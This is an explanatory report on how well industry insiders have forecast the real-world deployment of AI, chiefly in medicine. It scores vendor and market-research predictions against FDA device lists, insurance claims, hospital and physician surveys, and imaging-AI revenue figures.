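# How accurate industry insiders are when they forecast near-term AI deployment

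## What a deployment forecast claims and how it can be scored

A deployment forecast predicts how widely people will use a technology in real work by a given date. Such forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) come largely from insiders, meaning people who build, sell, fund or professionally use it. Hospitals plan around these forecasts, investors use them to value companies, and students consider them when choosing careers. Many of the dates have now passed, so anyone can check the forecasts against sales figures, surveys and records of use. Scoring them fairly takes care because the wording is often loose, few forecasters state a probability, and one sentence can contain several claims.

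### Capability, deployment and effect

The sentence "AI will read scans within five years" could be three kinds of forecast. It could be a capability forecast, meaning that a system will exist that finds disease in an X-ray as well as a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in interpreting medical images) does in tests. It could be a deployment forecast, meaning that most hospitals will run such a system on most of their scans. Or it could be an effect forecast, which is about what using the system will change, such as hospitals needing fewer radiologists or doctors catching more cancers.

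In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They separate when a capability first exists, when it is integrated into widely used products, and when it measurably affects things like productivity and jobs. In their example, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. The gap between the stages can be long. Sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after American factories began to adopt electricity.

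Breast screening shows how a forecast can be right on two counts and wrong on the third. In 1998 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, approved the first commercial program for marking suspicious spots on mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. According to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging*, such programs working alone caught a larger share of cancers than radiologists did in studies on test sets with extra cancer cases. By 2010 about 74% of US mammogram readings used one. By 2016 more than 92% of US facilities that offered digital mammography used one, according to *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*. A 1998 forecast that the software would catch a larger share of cancers than radiologists in tests, and that most US mammogram readings would use it within twelve years, would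 have been right.

If the same person had also predicted that the software would find more cancers in practice, the evidence would have counted against them. Mousa's September 2025 essay *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 community clinics. The seven clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. Larger registry studies also found no significant gain in accuracy, probably because the programs made an average of one or two false marks per case.

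A forecast can also fail one stage earlier. CheXNet, an AI model released in 2017, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Eight years later, Mousa found that AI in radiology was often confined to assisting doctors on a small subset of scans in each practice. In the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss a year-by-year account of AI up to 2026 that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021. They judge its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but its predictions about social effects wrong overall, even in direction, which Kokotajlo conceded.

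### The steps from a working product to routine use

A medical AI product that works in the laboratory still has to get through regulatory clearance, payment, purchase, connection to hospital computer systems and adoption by staff before it can help patients. Different people control each step, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the next.

AI medical devices need clearance before they can be deployed. In the US, the maker usually gets it by showing that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already authorised. Software that works without a doctor must meet stricter requirements than software that assists one, because its maker must also show that it will reject any scan outside its competence. A developer who retrains a cleared model needs approval again. Even so, clearance is now common. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based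 Medical Devices* (2026) reports 1,614 devices on the FDA's list as of September 2026, none of them using generative AI.

Payment is decided separately from approval, often by a stricter standard. In Japan, according to *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy Practice in Japan*, a maker can apply for insurance payment only after approval, and must then prove both clinical benefit and value for money. Hospitals there had taken up AI for colonoscopy very slowly before the public insurer announced extra payment for one tool in 2024. *Reimbursement in the age of generalist radiology artificial intelligence* reports that only two machine-learning algorithms had a permanent billing code in the United States as of December 2024. According to *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*, adoption of the mammography software was below 5% at first and rose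 steeply once Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, paid radiologists an extra $7 per screening mammogram for using it.

A hospital that can bill for a tool still has to decide to buy it. According to *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams*, it must pay for infrastructure, security, staff training, redesigned workflows and continuing performance checks as well as the licence. Large hospital groups can absorb these costs, but rural clinics often cannot. Malpractice insurance is another obstacle for software that works without a doctor, because many policies now cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed.

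Then someone has to connect the product so that its output appears in the records and screens clinicians already use. *Beyond Traditional Risk Scores* warns that without this, even the most accurate algorithm may never leave the research setting. The hospital also has to check that the model works on its own patients and scanners. Mousa reports that accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on data from other hospitals.

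Staff may not use a tool that their organisation has bought. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) summarises a long-standing theory by the sociologist Everett Rogers, in which an organisation passes through knowledge, persuasion, decision, implementation and confirmation. Most failures happen in the last two stages, after the decision to adopt, so a count of customers will tend to overstate real use. Staff may also use a tool badly. In a 2004 trial that Mousa describes, breast-screening specialists guided by computer prompts identified barely half of the cancers, while a group reading the same films without prompts caught 68%. Many of the specialists given prompts seem to have assumed that a film without one was clean.

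Benefit to patients is the stage of deployment with the least evidence. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial, and three to a trial whose main measure was a patient outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Their search could have missed unregistered studies, and a missing trial does not prove that a device fails. But for nearly all of these devices, nobody outside the company can yet tell whether a forecast of their effect on patients came true.

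The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that health AI matching human diagnostic accuracy in research often needs roughly three to five more years for approval, integration and training before wide deployment.

### Four measures

Most public forecasts give a date or a quantity but no probability, and they can be scored with two simple ratios. The lateness ratio divides the time an event took, counted from the date of the forecast, by the time the forecaster allowed, called the horizon. Suppose a vendor says in 2015 that half of a country's hospitals will use its product by 2018, a horizon of three years. If the country reaches half in 2024, the event took nine years and the ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 is on time. If someone checks in 2021 and the event still hasn't happened, the ratio is recorded as "at least 2". Such cases have to stay in the sample, because leaving them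 out removes the latest events and makes forecasters look more accurate than they were.

The overshoot ratio divides the quantity forecast for a date by the quantity observed on that date. If an analyst says in 2016 that sales will reach $800 million in 2020, and they reach $200 million, the ratio is 4.

The two ratios can differ widely for the same error. If the sales in that example double every year, they reach $800 million in 2022, two years late. They took six years to get there against a forecast of four, so the lateness ratio is only 1.5. In a fast-growing market, a modest delay produces a large overshoot. This is a reason not to average the two ratios or compare one forecaster's overshoot with another's lateness.

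Forecasts that do state probabilities allow finer measures. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of twenty events a 70% chance, about fourteen should occur. If only eight do (40%), the forecaster was overconfident. Good calibration isn't enough to make a forecast useful. If three in ten hospital AI projects reach routine use, a forecaster who gives every project a 30% chance is well calibrated but no help in choosing between them.

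The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it for weather forecasts. In its usual modern form it is the average of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Say a forecaster gives 80%, 60% and 30% to three events, and only the first happens. The squared gaps are 0.04, 0.36 and 0.09, and the score is their average, about 0.16. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25. (Brier's original version runs from 0 to 2, so old scores for yes-or-no questions need halving before anyone compares them with new ones.)

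The useful property of this score is that exaggeration costs the forecaster. If the forecaster really believes an event has probability $q$ but states $p$, the score they should expect is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The forecaster cannot control the last term, and the other is smallest when $p=q$. Someone who believes 30% but announces 90% should expect a score of 0.57, compared with 0.21 for announcing 30%. Ordinary public forecasting has no such penalty for misreporting a belief.

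An average Brier score can still mislead because a remarkable skill may improve it only a little. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of fifty coin-flip questions mixed with fifty about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no skill on the coin flips scores about 0.125, compared with about 0.149 for a forecaster with no skill on either kind. The paper recommends reporting several measures together.

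### Why one missed date says little

If a vendor gives a 60% chance that most hospitals will use a product by 2025, and they don't, that single miss is only weak evidence that the vendor is too optimistic. Even a well-calibrated forecaster misses four in ten forecasts of that kind. Suppose the vendor is equally likely to be well calibrated or an optimist whose "60%" events happen only 40% of the time. One miss raises the chance that the vendor is an optimist from 50% to 60%. Seven misses out of ten would raise it to about 83%.

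That arithmetic assumes ten independent tests. Ten forecasts about one product are closer to a single test, because one regulatory delay can make them all wrong. A miss is also much stronger evidence of poor calibration when the forecaster claimed near-certainty, since a calibrated forecaster who says 99% should be wrong only once in a hundred times. A one-off event such as the arrival of AGI provides no series of forecasts to examine, and Sarma and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet check a forecaster's calibration on it.

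### Three traps in judging old forecasts

Vague wording is the most common problem, because small changes of phrase can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while for the full automation of labour it was 2116. A judge who knows the outcome can nearly always find one reading of a vague forecast that makes it true and another that makes it false. It is best to choose the reading before looking at the outcome, and to score both readings where two are reasonable.

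People remember spectacular failures, such as Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that hospitals should stop training radiologists. If sixty of a hundred forecasts came true on time, but the five that became famous were all among the other forty, anyone judging from memory would put the success rate at zero. Selection can also make forecasters look better than they are, since companies have good reason to advertise the predictions that worked, and Abulibdeh and colleagues note that negative findings about medical AI are seldom published. A fair test needs a reference class, the set of past cases used to judge a new one, chosen by a rule that ignores how those cases turned out.

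Finally, a definition can change before a forecast comes due, as happened with the FDA's list of AI devices. AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices* reported that when the list held 950 devices, the agency was compiling it from public summaries, product codes and manufacturers' materials. Carey's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* reports that by July 2025 the agency was identifying devices mainly by AI-related terms in their authorisation summaries or by their classification. The FDA also adds some devices to its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* late, when their summaries were not public in time for an earlier update, so the total for a past date can keep growing. Someone who forecast the list's length in 2023 was therefore forecasting a number that the FDA later began to count differently.

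### Who counts as an insider

An insider can be the head of a software company, an investor in it, a university researcher who trains similar models or a radiologist who uses such models. These people know different things and have different stakes, meaning what they gain in sales, investment or standing if others believe the forecast.

Vendors know their own product plans and have the most direct stake. Abulibdeh and colleagues report that investors value young medical AI companies far more on milestones such as FDA clearance than on evidence of benefit. They also found that industry sponsored 32 of the 34 registered trials they identified. Academic researchers know the most about what AI can do but may never have seen how a hospital decides what to buy. Their stake is mostly reputation and research funding, and Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may over-represent researchers who are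 optimistic about their field. Clinicians see what happens after the purchase. Their stake can bias them in either direction, since a tool may relieve them of tedious work or threaten their income.

Pooling the three groups would hide the most useful comparison, which is between vendors and academics who understand the same technology. If their dates clearly differ, commercial interest is a plausible reason, although vendors may also have information that academics lack. If both groups' dates are too early by about the same amount, the cause is more likely something they share, such as judging readiness by test results. Expertise alone doesn't guarantee accuracy. One analysis of 95 old predictions about AI timelines, which Sarma and colleagues cite, found the experts' forecasts "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions".

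### Medicine as the test case

Medicine suits this kind of checking because many of its forecasts include dates, and regulators, insurers and repeated surveys record adoption. But medicine may not be typical. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that coding assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years of release, and no regulator had to clear them first. Mousa reports that machines make 94% of content-moderation decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram.

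Deployment can be slow without being later than forecast, because a forecaster who knows that clearance, payment and integration take years can allow for that time. A high lateness ratio in medicine therefore measures how badly forecasters misjudged these obstacles. It applies to another field only to the extent that forecasters there also overlook obstacles.

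## What hospitals and doctors actually use

The main records of how far medical AI has spread in the United States are the FDA's list of cleared devices, insurance claims, and surveys of hospitals and doctors. They measure different steps between a working product and routine use, so the same forecast can look accurate by one record and badly wrong by another.

### Cleared devices

The FDA's list of AI medical devices is the easiest record to check. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a consultancy's guide, sorts the September 2026 version by decision date. The FDA authorised 42 AI devices in the two decades to 2015, 114 in 2020, 226 in 2023 and 335 in 2025. It authorised another 181 in the first half of 2026, bringing the total to 1,614, about three quarters of them for radiology. A 2020 forecast that annual authorisations would triple in five years would have been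 almost exactly right.

Late additions have raised the list's past totals. The list held 691 devices on 19 October 2023, but the September 2026 version shows 807 decisions up to that day, 17% more. A forecast of 800 devices by that date would have looked too high then but looks accurate now.

The bigger problem with the FDA's count is that it includes a device once whether a thousand hospitals use it or none do. It may also overstate the number of distinct products. GE HealthCare alone holds 120 radiology authorisations, and some entries are probably new versions of old products, since a retrained model can need a new clearance. The list also omits much of the software that hospitals use every day, because the FDA regulates only some of it. The count is a good way to check forecasts of how fast companies will get products through the regulator, but it is close to useless for checking forecasts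 of how many patients those products will reach.

### Insurance claims

An American clinic bills an insurer by sending a claim that lists each service by a code. The codes, called Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), come from the American Medical Association (AMA), the main professional body for American doctors. Most AI software has no code of its own, so a hospital that runs a program on a chest X-ray bills only for the X-ray. But the AMA has created codes for a few AI services, and each claim with one of those codes records a use on a particular patient. Many of these codes are temporary, and the AMA uses them to track how widely doctors use a new technique before it decides on a permanent code.

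Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, searched 11 billion claims from January 2018 to June 2023 for AI billing codes. Only two types of tool had more than 10,000 claims. One, with 67,306, helps diagnose coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart. The other, with 15,097, checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes. Of the 16 procedures with AI codes, 12 had no more than 1,000 claims and two had none. By then the FDA had cleared more than 500 AI devices.

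Those numbers are low partly because the codes were new. Fifteen of the 16 procedures got their codes in 2021 or later, and the typical code was about a year old. The database also covered mainly people with private insurance, perhaps 40% of all US claims, so national totals would be higher.

Studies with data to the end of 2023 found steep growth from a tiny base. *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used a different set of private-insurance claims and counted 335 AI services in 2018 and 6,939 in 2023. Over those six years, 8,272 of about 16 million adults received one, or roughly one in 1,900. The heart tool accounted for three quarters of the uses.

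The number of Medicare patients who received a separately billed AI service rose from 2,582 in 2018 to 104,769 in 2023, according to *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*, an analysis by the consulting firm Manatt. Some of that increase may come from a clinical trial at the Mayo Clinic rather than ordinary adoption. Manatt thinks the trial probably explains many of the almost 40,000 patients who had an AI reading of an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) under a billing code that began only in January 2023. Excluding all of those patients would still leave around 65,000 in 2023, about 25 times the 2018 figure.

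Press coverage, such as *AI-related Medicare claims are on the rise* (DeSilva, 2025), reported this as growth of 4,000%. The figure is correct but a poor guide to how common the services were. Even in Minnesota, Mayo's home state and the one with by far the highest rate, only about 1.3% of Medicare patients received any of them in 2023.

The heart tool reached a much larger share of hospitals than of patients. HeartFlow's program uses a CT scan of the heart's arteries to estimate how far a narrowing restricts blood flow, which can spare the patient an invasive test. Medicare began paying for it in 2018. Zink, Boone, Joynt Maddox and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicare*, found that claims rose from 1,083 that year to 12,363 in 2022, while the number of hospitals billing for it rose from 66 to 323. Of the hospitals that performed this type of scan, 17% had billed for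 the program at least once, but only 2.2% of patients who had a diagnostic scan of this type got the analysis. The typical billing hospital had submitted 30 claims in five years.

Many scans are clear enough without the extra analysis, and a five-year average understates use towards the end of the period, so it would be unfair to call 2.2% a failure. The eye tool is a better test because doctors advise nearly everyone with diabetes to have regular eye checks. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* cites an analysis in which fewer than 5% of diabetic patients had AI screening between 2019 and 2023.

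The most recent claims data come from Serif Health, which sells data on insurers' prices and has an interest in the market. Its report, *AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Pajerowski, 2026), followed 48 billing codes for AI services through a national sample of claims. The number of patients receiving these services rose from 6,300 in January 2024 to almost 17,000 in December 2025. More than 200,000 healthcare organisations had agreed prices with insurers for at least some of the services, though an agreed price does not show that an organisation owns the tool. In the claims sample, only about 1,000 providers a month were billing for the services in late 2025. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, since one counts organisations across the country and the other counts billers in a sample, but the gap is too wide for that difference to explain all of it.

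Insurance claims give only a minimum for AI use, and real use can be much higher. Insurers refuse many claims, so the count depends on whether a researcher uses bills sent or bills paid. Morton reports in *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims* that radiologists billed Medicare for 53,586 AI services in 2023 and that Medicare paid for 17,014. Far more use never produces an AI claim. A hospital that buys a program to flag urgent scans usually pays for it from its own budget. Modern AI for mammograms shares a billing code with the software of the 1990s, so nobody can separate the two in claims. Some stroke-detection software earns hospitals a supplement to their inpatient payment, which these studies didn't track. American claims also don't cover the English health service's chest imaging programme or European radiologists, whose use of AI shows up mainly in surveys.

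### Surveys of hospitals and doctors

Surveys cover software that doesn't appear in claims. The broadest is the American Hospital Association's annual survey on information technology, which goes to the person at each hospital who knows most about the subject. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed the answers of 2,203 hospitals from April to October 2025, weighted to represent the country. Some form of AI was used by 81% of hospitals, and 69% used predictive AI, which estimates the chance of an outcome from patient data. The most common predictive use was forecasting how inpatients' health would develop, at 70%. (The figures for single uses come from a separate question, which is presumably why this one is slightly above the 69% total.) Hospitals also used AI to help interpret medical images (55%) and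 for scheduling (53%).

In 2024, 71% of hospitals reported predictive AI connected to their electronic health records, the software that holds patients' notes and results. In 2025, 57% did. Hospitals are unlikely to have removed that much software in a year, so the drop probably reflects a change in the questions or in who answered them.

The AMA's survey of doctors has a similar problem, which changes the trend. The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, said that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. The underlying report, *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), describes the 81% as physicians reporting "any awareness or use of AI". That figure combines the 72% of physicians surveyed in January and February 2026 who picked at least one use from a list with the 9% who weren't sure which AI uses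 their practice offered. The AMA's 2024 figure of 66% also included 18% who were unsure.

Counting only physicians who named a use gives 38% in 2023, 48% in 2024 and 72% in early 2026, which shows adoption speeding up. The published figures of 38%, 66% and 81% make it look as if adoption was slowing down, so anyone extrapolating from them would have wrongly expected growth to slow. Neither series is fully comparable across years, because the AMA lengthened its list of uses from 15 to 17 and began to include partly completed questionnaires.

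Even the stricter figure is much higher than the share of patients whose care involves AI. A hospital can truthfully report using AI if one department runs one program. If 20 of a hospital's 400 doctors use a tool, each for a tenth of their patients, the hospital counts as using AI, though the tool is used for about 0.5% of its patients. About 70% of American hospitals belong to a hospital group, and a single purchase by the group can change many answers to yes, which widens the gap. The AMA asks physicians which uses they "currently incorporate" into their practice but not how often, so a doctor who tried a tool once this week and one who uses it at every appointment can give the same answer.

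### Note-writing tools and chatbots

Adoption was fastest for generative AI, which produces new text or images. Its most common use in hospitals is ambient documentation, in which software records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts a structured note for the doctor to check. Richwine and colleagues found that 73% of hospitals used it by 2025, more than used any other kind of AI. Such tools were not yet widespread two years earlier. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which a quarter of 100 leading healthcare organisations were using generative AI of any kind.

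The table below combines the hospital surveys with the AMA's. A dash means that the sources give no comparable figure.

| Share reporting use | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals: generative AI connected to health records | – | 31.5% | 61% | – |
| Hospitals: any generative AI | – | – | 77% | – |
| Hospitals: note-writing from recorded visits | – | – | 73% | – |
| Physicians: at least one named AI use | 38% | 48% | – | 72% |
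| Physicians: summaries of research and standards of care | – | 13% | – | 39% |
| Physicians: visit notes, charts or billing codes | – | 21% | – | 28% |

Hospitals' forecasts of their own AI use were modestly too low. In the 2024 survey, 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI connected to their records and another 24.7% planned to have it within a year, which would have brought the total to about 56%. The 2025 figure was 61%, so the overshoot ratio was 0.92. Everson and colleagues had concluded that half of hospitals would be using it by the end of 2025. Richwine and colleagues write that the 2025 result "far exceeded" the projections, but they compare those projections with the 77% of hospitals using any generative AI, while the 2024 question covered only AI connected to the records.

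The result is still unusual, because plans to buy software usually slip, and these hospitals as a group did slightly more than they had planned. But the administrators were predicting only their own purchases over the next twelve months, which is about the easiest deployment forecast to make. Their accuracy is weak evidence of how well a vendor can predict the whole market five years out.

The nearest measure of chatbot use is the AMA's question about summaries of medical research and standards of care, which would cover both general chatbots and specialised medical search tools. The share of physicians using AI for this tripled from 13% in 2024 to 39% in early 2026, making it the most common use on the AMA's list. Many of these doctors already knew the technology from personal use, since 35% of those surveyed used some AI system daily for personal purposes. The AMA also collected a forecast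 that can soon be checked. Among physicians who considered the task relevant to their work, 70% were already using AI for research summaries or expected to start by the end of 2026. For notes, charts and billing codes, the figure was 61%.

These tools skipped several of the steps that slow down medical devices, most importantly FDA clearance. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the 21st Century Cures Act excludes software for administrative support and for keeping patient records from the legal definition of a device. It also excludes some software that advises clinicians, as long as they can review the basis for the advice themselves. A company whose product only drafts notes can therefore generally sell it without seeking clearance. The FDA's device list contains no generative AI devices, so a forecaster who watched only that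 list would have missed the fastest adoption in the field. As late as August 2026, the FDA was still asking the public how it should regulate generative AI devices.

Payment was also simpler. A note-writing tool doesn't need its own billing code if the hospital thinks it saves enough of doctors' time to be worth the price. It may also bring in money, because insurers pay more for complex visits and fuller notes can justify billing a visit as complex. The analytics firm Trilliant Health has linked hospitals' adoption of these tools to more visits billed at higher levels, and suggests that doctors may previously have billed for less work than they did. The tools can't be the whole explanation, though, because in Trilliant Health's own figures the share of emergency visits billed at one of the higher levels rose from 32.5% in 2018 to 39.6% in 2023, mostly before hospitals had such software.

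Note-writing tools also took less work to connect, since they mainly need a microphone, while a model that predicts sepsis needs a steady supply of structured data from the patient's record. Richwine and colleagues found that 85% of hospitals with generative AI used products from outside developers, compared with 68% of those with predictive AI. Hospitals using records software from Epic, the market leader, were still about 20 percentage points more likely to adopt either kind of AI.

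Doctors also had reasons to want these tools. The software takes over paperwork that many of them dislike, and it is much easier for a doctor who was in the room to spot an error in the draft than to judge whether a program is right about a faint shadow on a scan. In the AMA survey, 73% of physicians thought automating administrative work could affect burnout and wellbeing.

In 2025, 73% of American hospitals had AI note-writing software. A few months later, 28% of physicians in an AMA survey said they used AI for visit notes, charts or billing codes, only seven points more than in 2024. The two figures cover different groups, since only about a quarter of the AMA's respondents worked mainly in hospitals. Still, a forecaster would have been right to predict that most American hospitals would have AI note-writing software by 2025, but wrong to predict that most American doctors would be using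 it by early 2026.

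## Market and sales forecasts for medical AI compared with revenue

Revenue is another measure of how far medical AI has spread. Unlike insurance claims, it includes software that hospitals buy from their own budgets, but it counts an unused licence the same as one in daily use. Market research firms publish revenue forecasts every year, and each gives an amount and a date, so they are among the easiest deployment forecasts to score. However, actual revenue is hard to establish because many vendors are private companies, and estimates of their past sales often come from the same firms that made the forecasts.

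### One forecaster's record since 2017

Signify Research, a British firm that sells analysis of health technology markets, has forecast sales of AI for medical imaging almost every year since 2017. In August 2018 it forecast that sales would pass $2 billion by 2023, according to Imaging Technology News' *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging to Top $2 Billion by 2023* (2018). The forecast covered software that detects, measures or helps to diagnose disease on scans.

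In July 2023, Signify Research (2023) put 2022 sales at $576 million and forecast growth of 25% a year, to $1.73 billion by 2027. At that rate, 2023 sales would have been $720 million, very close to the figure published later. Thompson and Baker (2024), two of the firm's analysts, put 2023 sales at "over $700 million", a rise of more than $150 million on 2022. That implies sales of at least $726 million if the 2022 figure had not been revised. The 2018 forecast therefore had an overshoot ratio of about 2.8.

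Signify had lowered its forecasts well before then. In September 2020 its senior analyst, Parekh (2020), forecast almost $1.5 billion by 2024. Signify Research (2021) then forecast almost $1.2 billion by 2025, and Signify Research (2022) almost $1.4 billion by 2026. The table compares each forecast with the firm's own later figures. Radiology Business' *Radiology AI vendors shift focus to workflow integration and enterprise value* gives $749 million for 2024, based on Signify's data. The figures for 2025 onwards are projections that grow the 2024 figure by 17.7% a year, which is Signify's latest forecast according to *Beyond the algorithm* (Ahmed, 2025).

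| Forecast made | Sales forecast | Year due | Signify's later figure | Overshoot ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 (broader definition) | about $600m | 2021 | $400m–$500m | 1.2–1.5 |
| August 2018 | over $2bn | 2023 | over $700m | 2.8 |
| September 2020 | almost $1.5bn | 2024 | $749m | 2.0 |
| July 2021 | almost $1.2bn | 2025 | $880m (projected) | 1.4 |
| 2022 | almost $1.4bn | 2026 | $1.04bn (projected) | 1.3 |
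| July 2023 | $1.73bn | 2027 | $1.22bn (projected) | 1.4 |
| July 2024 | over $2bn | 2028 | $1.44bn (projected) | 1.4 |

The apparent improvement in the lower half of the table depends on a growth forecast that may itself be too high. In 2023 Signify forecast growth of 25% a year, but sales grew about 14% a year, from $576 million in 2022 to $749 million in 2024. If sales keep growing at 14%, they will reach about $1.1 billion in 2027, and the 2023 forecast for that year will have been 1.6 times actual sales.

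In 2018 Signify expected the market to reach $2 billion in five years. In 2024 it expected this to happen in 2028, and the growth rate in its 2025 update implies about 2030, again five years away. If the market reaches $2 billion in 2030, it will have taken twelve years instead of the forecast five, a lateness ratio of 2.4.

The 2017 forecasts were much more accurate. Signify Research estimated that sales of image analysis software would reach nearly $300 million that year and more than double by 2021. Its definition included any software that automatically measures anatomy, whether or not it used machine learning. AuntMinnie's *Machine learning in radiology targets efficiency* puts such measuring tools at nearly three quarters of 2016 sales, and many had been on sale for years. The later definition is narrower, so the overshoot factor of 1.2 to 1.5 probably slightly overstates the 2017 forecast's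 error.

In February of the same year, Simon Harris of Signify Research (2017) also forecast that the market for deep learning alone, the machine-learning method behind most recent image AI, would reach $300 million by 2021. Nobody seems to have published a 2021 sales figure for deep learning alone, but a rough check is possible. In its 2021 report, Signify attributed about a third of the market to AI tools bundled with older visualisation software. Excluding those tools from 2021 sales leaves roughly $270 million to $330 million. If most of the remaining products used deep learning, the forecast was about right. Signify Research had expected hospitals to "wait and see" before investing.

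Signify Research became far more optimistic between 2017 and 2018. For both forecasts to be right, sales would have had to more than triple in two years, from about $600 million in 2021 to $2 billion in 2023. The reasons it gave in 2018 were mostly about supply and mood: products were appearing faster than ever, radiologists had become more enthusiastic over the previous 12 to 18 months, and large technology companies such as Tencent and Alibaba had entered the field. These reasons were probably true, but they were weak evidence of how many hospitals would pay.

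### Known obstacles, wrong timing

In 2018 Signify's analysts listed four obstacles to adoption: regulators had approved few products, few large studies had tested the software in real clinics, the results did not yet appear inside radiologists' normal software, and hospitals disliked dealing with many small vendors. They expected the industry's combined research spending to "knock down the remaining barriers" over the coming years. In 2025 Ahmed still gave poor integration as a main reason for slow adoption and for the cut in the growth forecast.

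The 2018 list omitted payment, although the firm had written a year earlier that lack of insurance payment was holding back lung-cancer software. Parekh included it in 2020. By 2022 Signify was calling it one of the most significant barriers, and in 2024 Thompson and Baker suggested that vendors caught up in the hype might have overlooked who would pay. The data company MedScout later concluded that payment determines which imaging AI tools reach wide use, according to Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026). That fits the history of the mammography software, which spread quickly after Medicare began paying extra for it.

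The pandemic, which nobody could have allowed for in 2018, explains some of the error in that year's forecast. It excuses the 2020 forecast much less, because Parekh wrote it in September 2020, with the pandemic under way, and noted that growth had already been slower than many in the industry expected. The forecast was still twice the actual revenue because Parekh assumed that growth would accelerate to a peak of 44% in 2022 as the pandemic eased. In the 2021 report, Parekh moved the peak to 2023, lowered it to 33%, and acknowledged that growth had been "slower than anticipated".

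Signify also expected sales to spread across more areas of medicine, but they became more concentrated. Four areas (heart, brain, breast and lung) brought in 86% of revenue in 2019. Parekh forecast that their share would be above 75% in 2024, which implied a fall of up to eleven points as new prostate and liver products found buyers. The 2021 report forecast 82% for 2025. But the share was 87% in 2021, 88% in 2022 and 89% in 2023. Sales still come mainly from a few uses, such as stroke alerts and heart scan analysis, where the need is urgent or insurers pay. A forecast that adds up expected sales in many new areas will be too high if most of those areas never develop, even if the leading products sell well.

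The firm's descriptions of the market changed in a similar way. In 2022 it thought radiology AI was "on the cusp" of moving from enthusiasts to ordinary buyers. A year later it wrote that most uses had not yet made that move. In 2024 Thompson and Baker wrote that the move was under way, but also that adoption was "in its infancy". Nobody can score statements like these for accuracy, which is a good reason to prefer the dollar figures.

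### Frost & Sullivan's two forecasts

Frost & Sullivan (2016), a consulting and market research firm, estimated that AI earned $633.8 million across healthcare in 2014 and would earn $6,662.2 million in 2021, growing 40% a year. In September 2018 the firm forecast $6.16 billion by 2022, with growth of 68.55% a year from 2018 (Frost & Sullivan, 2018).

The firm's two forecasts end in nearly the same place, but they imply very different markets in 2018. Working forward from 2014 and back from 2022 gives

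$$0.634 \times 1.40^4 \approx 2.4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{6.16}{1.6855^4} \approx 0.76$$

in billions of dollars. The starting point of the later forecast was less than a third of the level that the earlier one had predicted for that year. Only a much steeper growth rate brought the total back above $6 billion.

Part of the gap comes from a change of definition. The 2016 forecast covered AI systems across healthcare, including support for doctors' decisions and hospital workflows. The 2018 forecast covered "healthcare IT", meaning the main types of healthcare software that vendors were using AI to improve. If this difference explained the whole gap, healthcare IT would have made up about 31% of all healthcare AI sales in 2018 and 55% by 2021, a fast but not absurd rise. If the definitions were the same, sales had grown by less than 5% a year since 2014, and the firm expected annual growth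 to jump to nearly 70%.

The gap is probably partly a real shortfall, since Frost & Sullivan itself wrote in 2018 that AI uptake in healthcare IT had been slow, with only 15–20% of users actively using AI to change how they delivered care. The ratio of the two 2018 figures, 3.2, is best read as an upper limit on how far the 2016 forecast overshot for that year, assuming the firm's later estimate was sound.

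The 2021 target is harder to check because no later figure has the same scope. Signify's estimates for imaging, one of the more developed uses, were $400 million to $500 million that year. For the 2016 forecast to be right, all other uses had to bring in more than $6 billion. That seems unlikely given how little AI most hospitals were using, but the total might have reached that amount if it included drug research and insurers' software.

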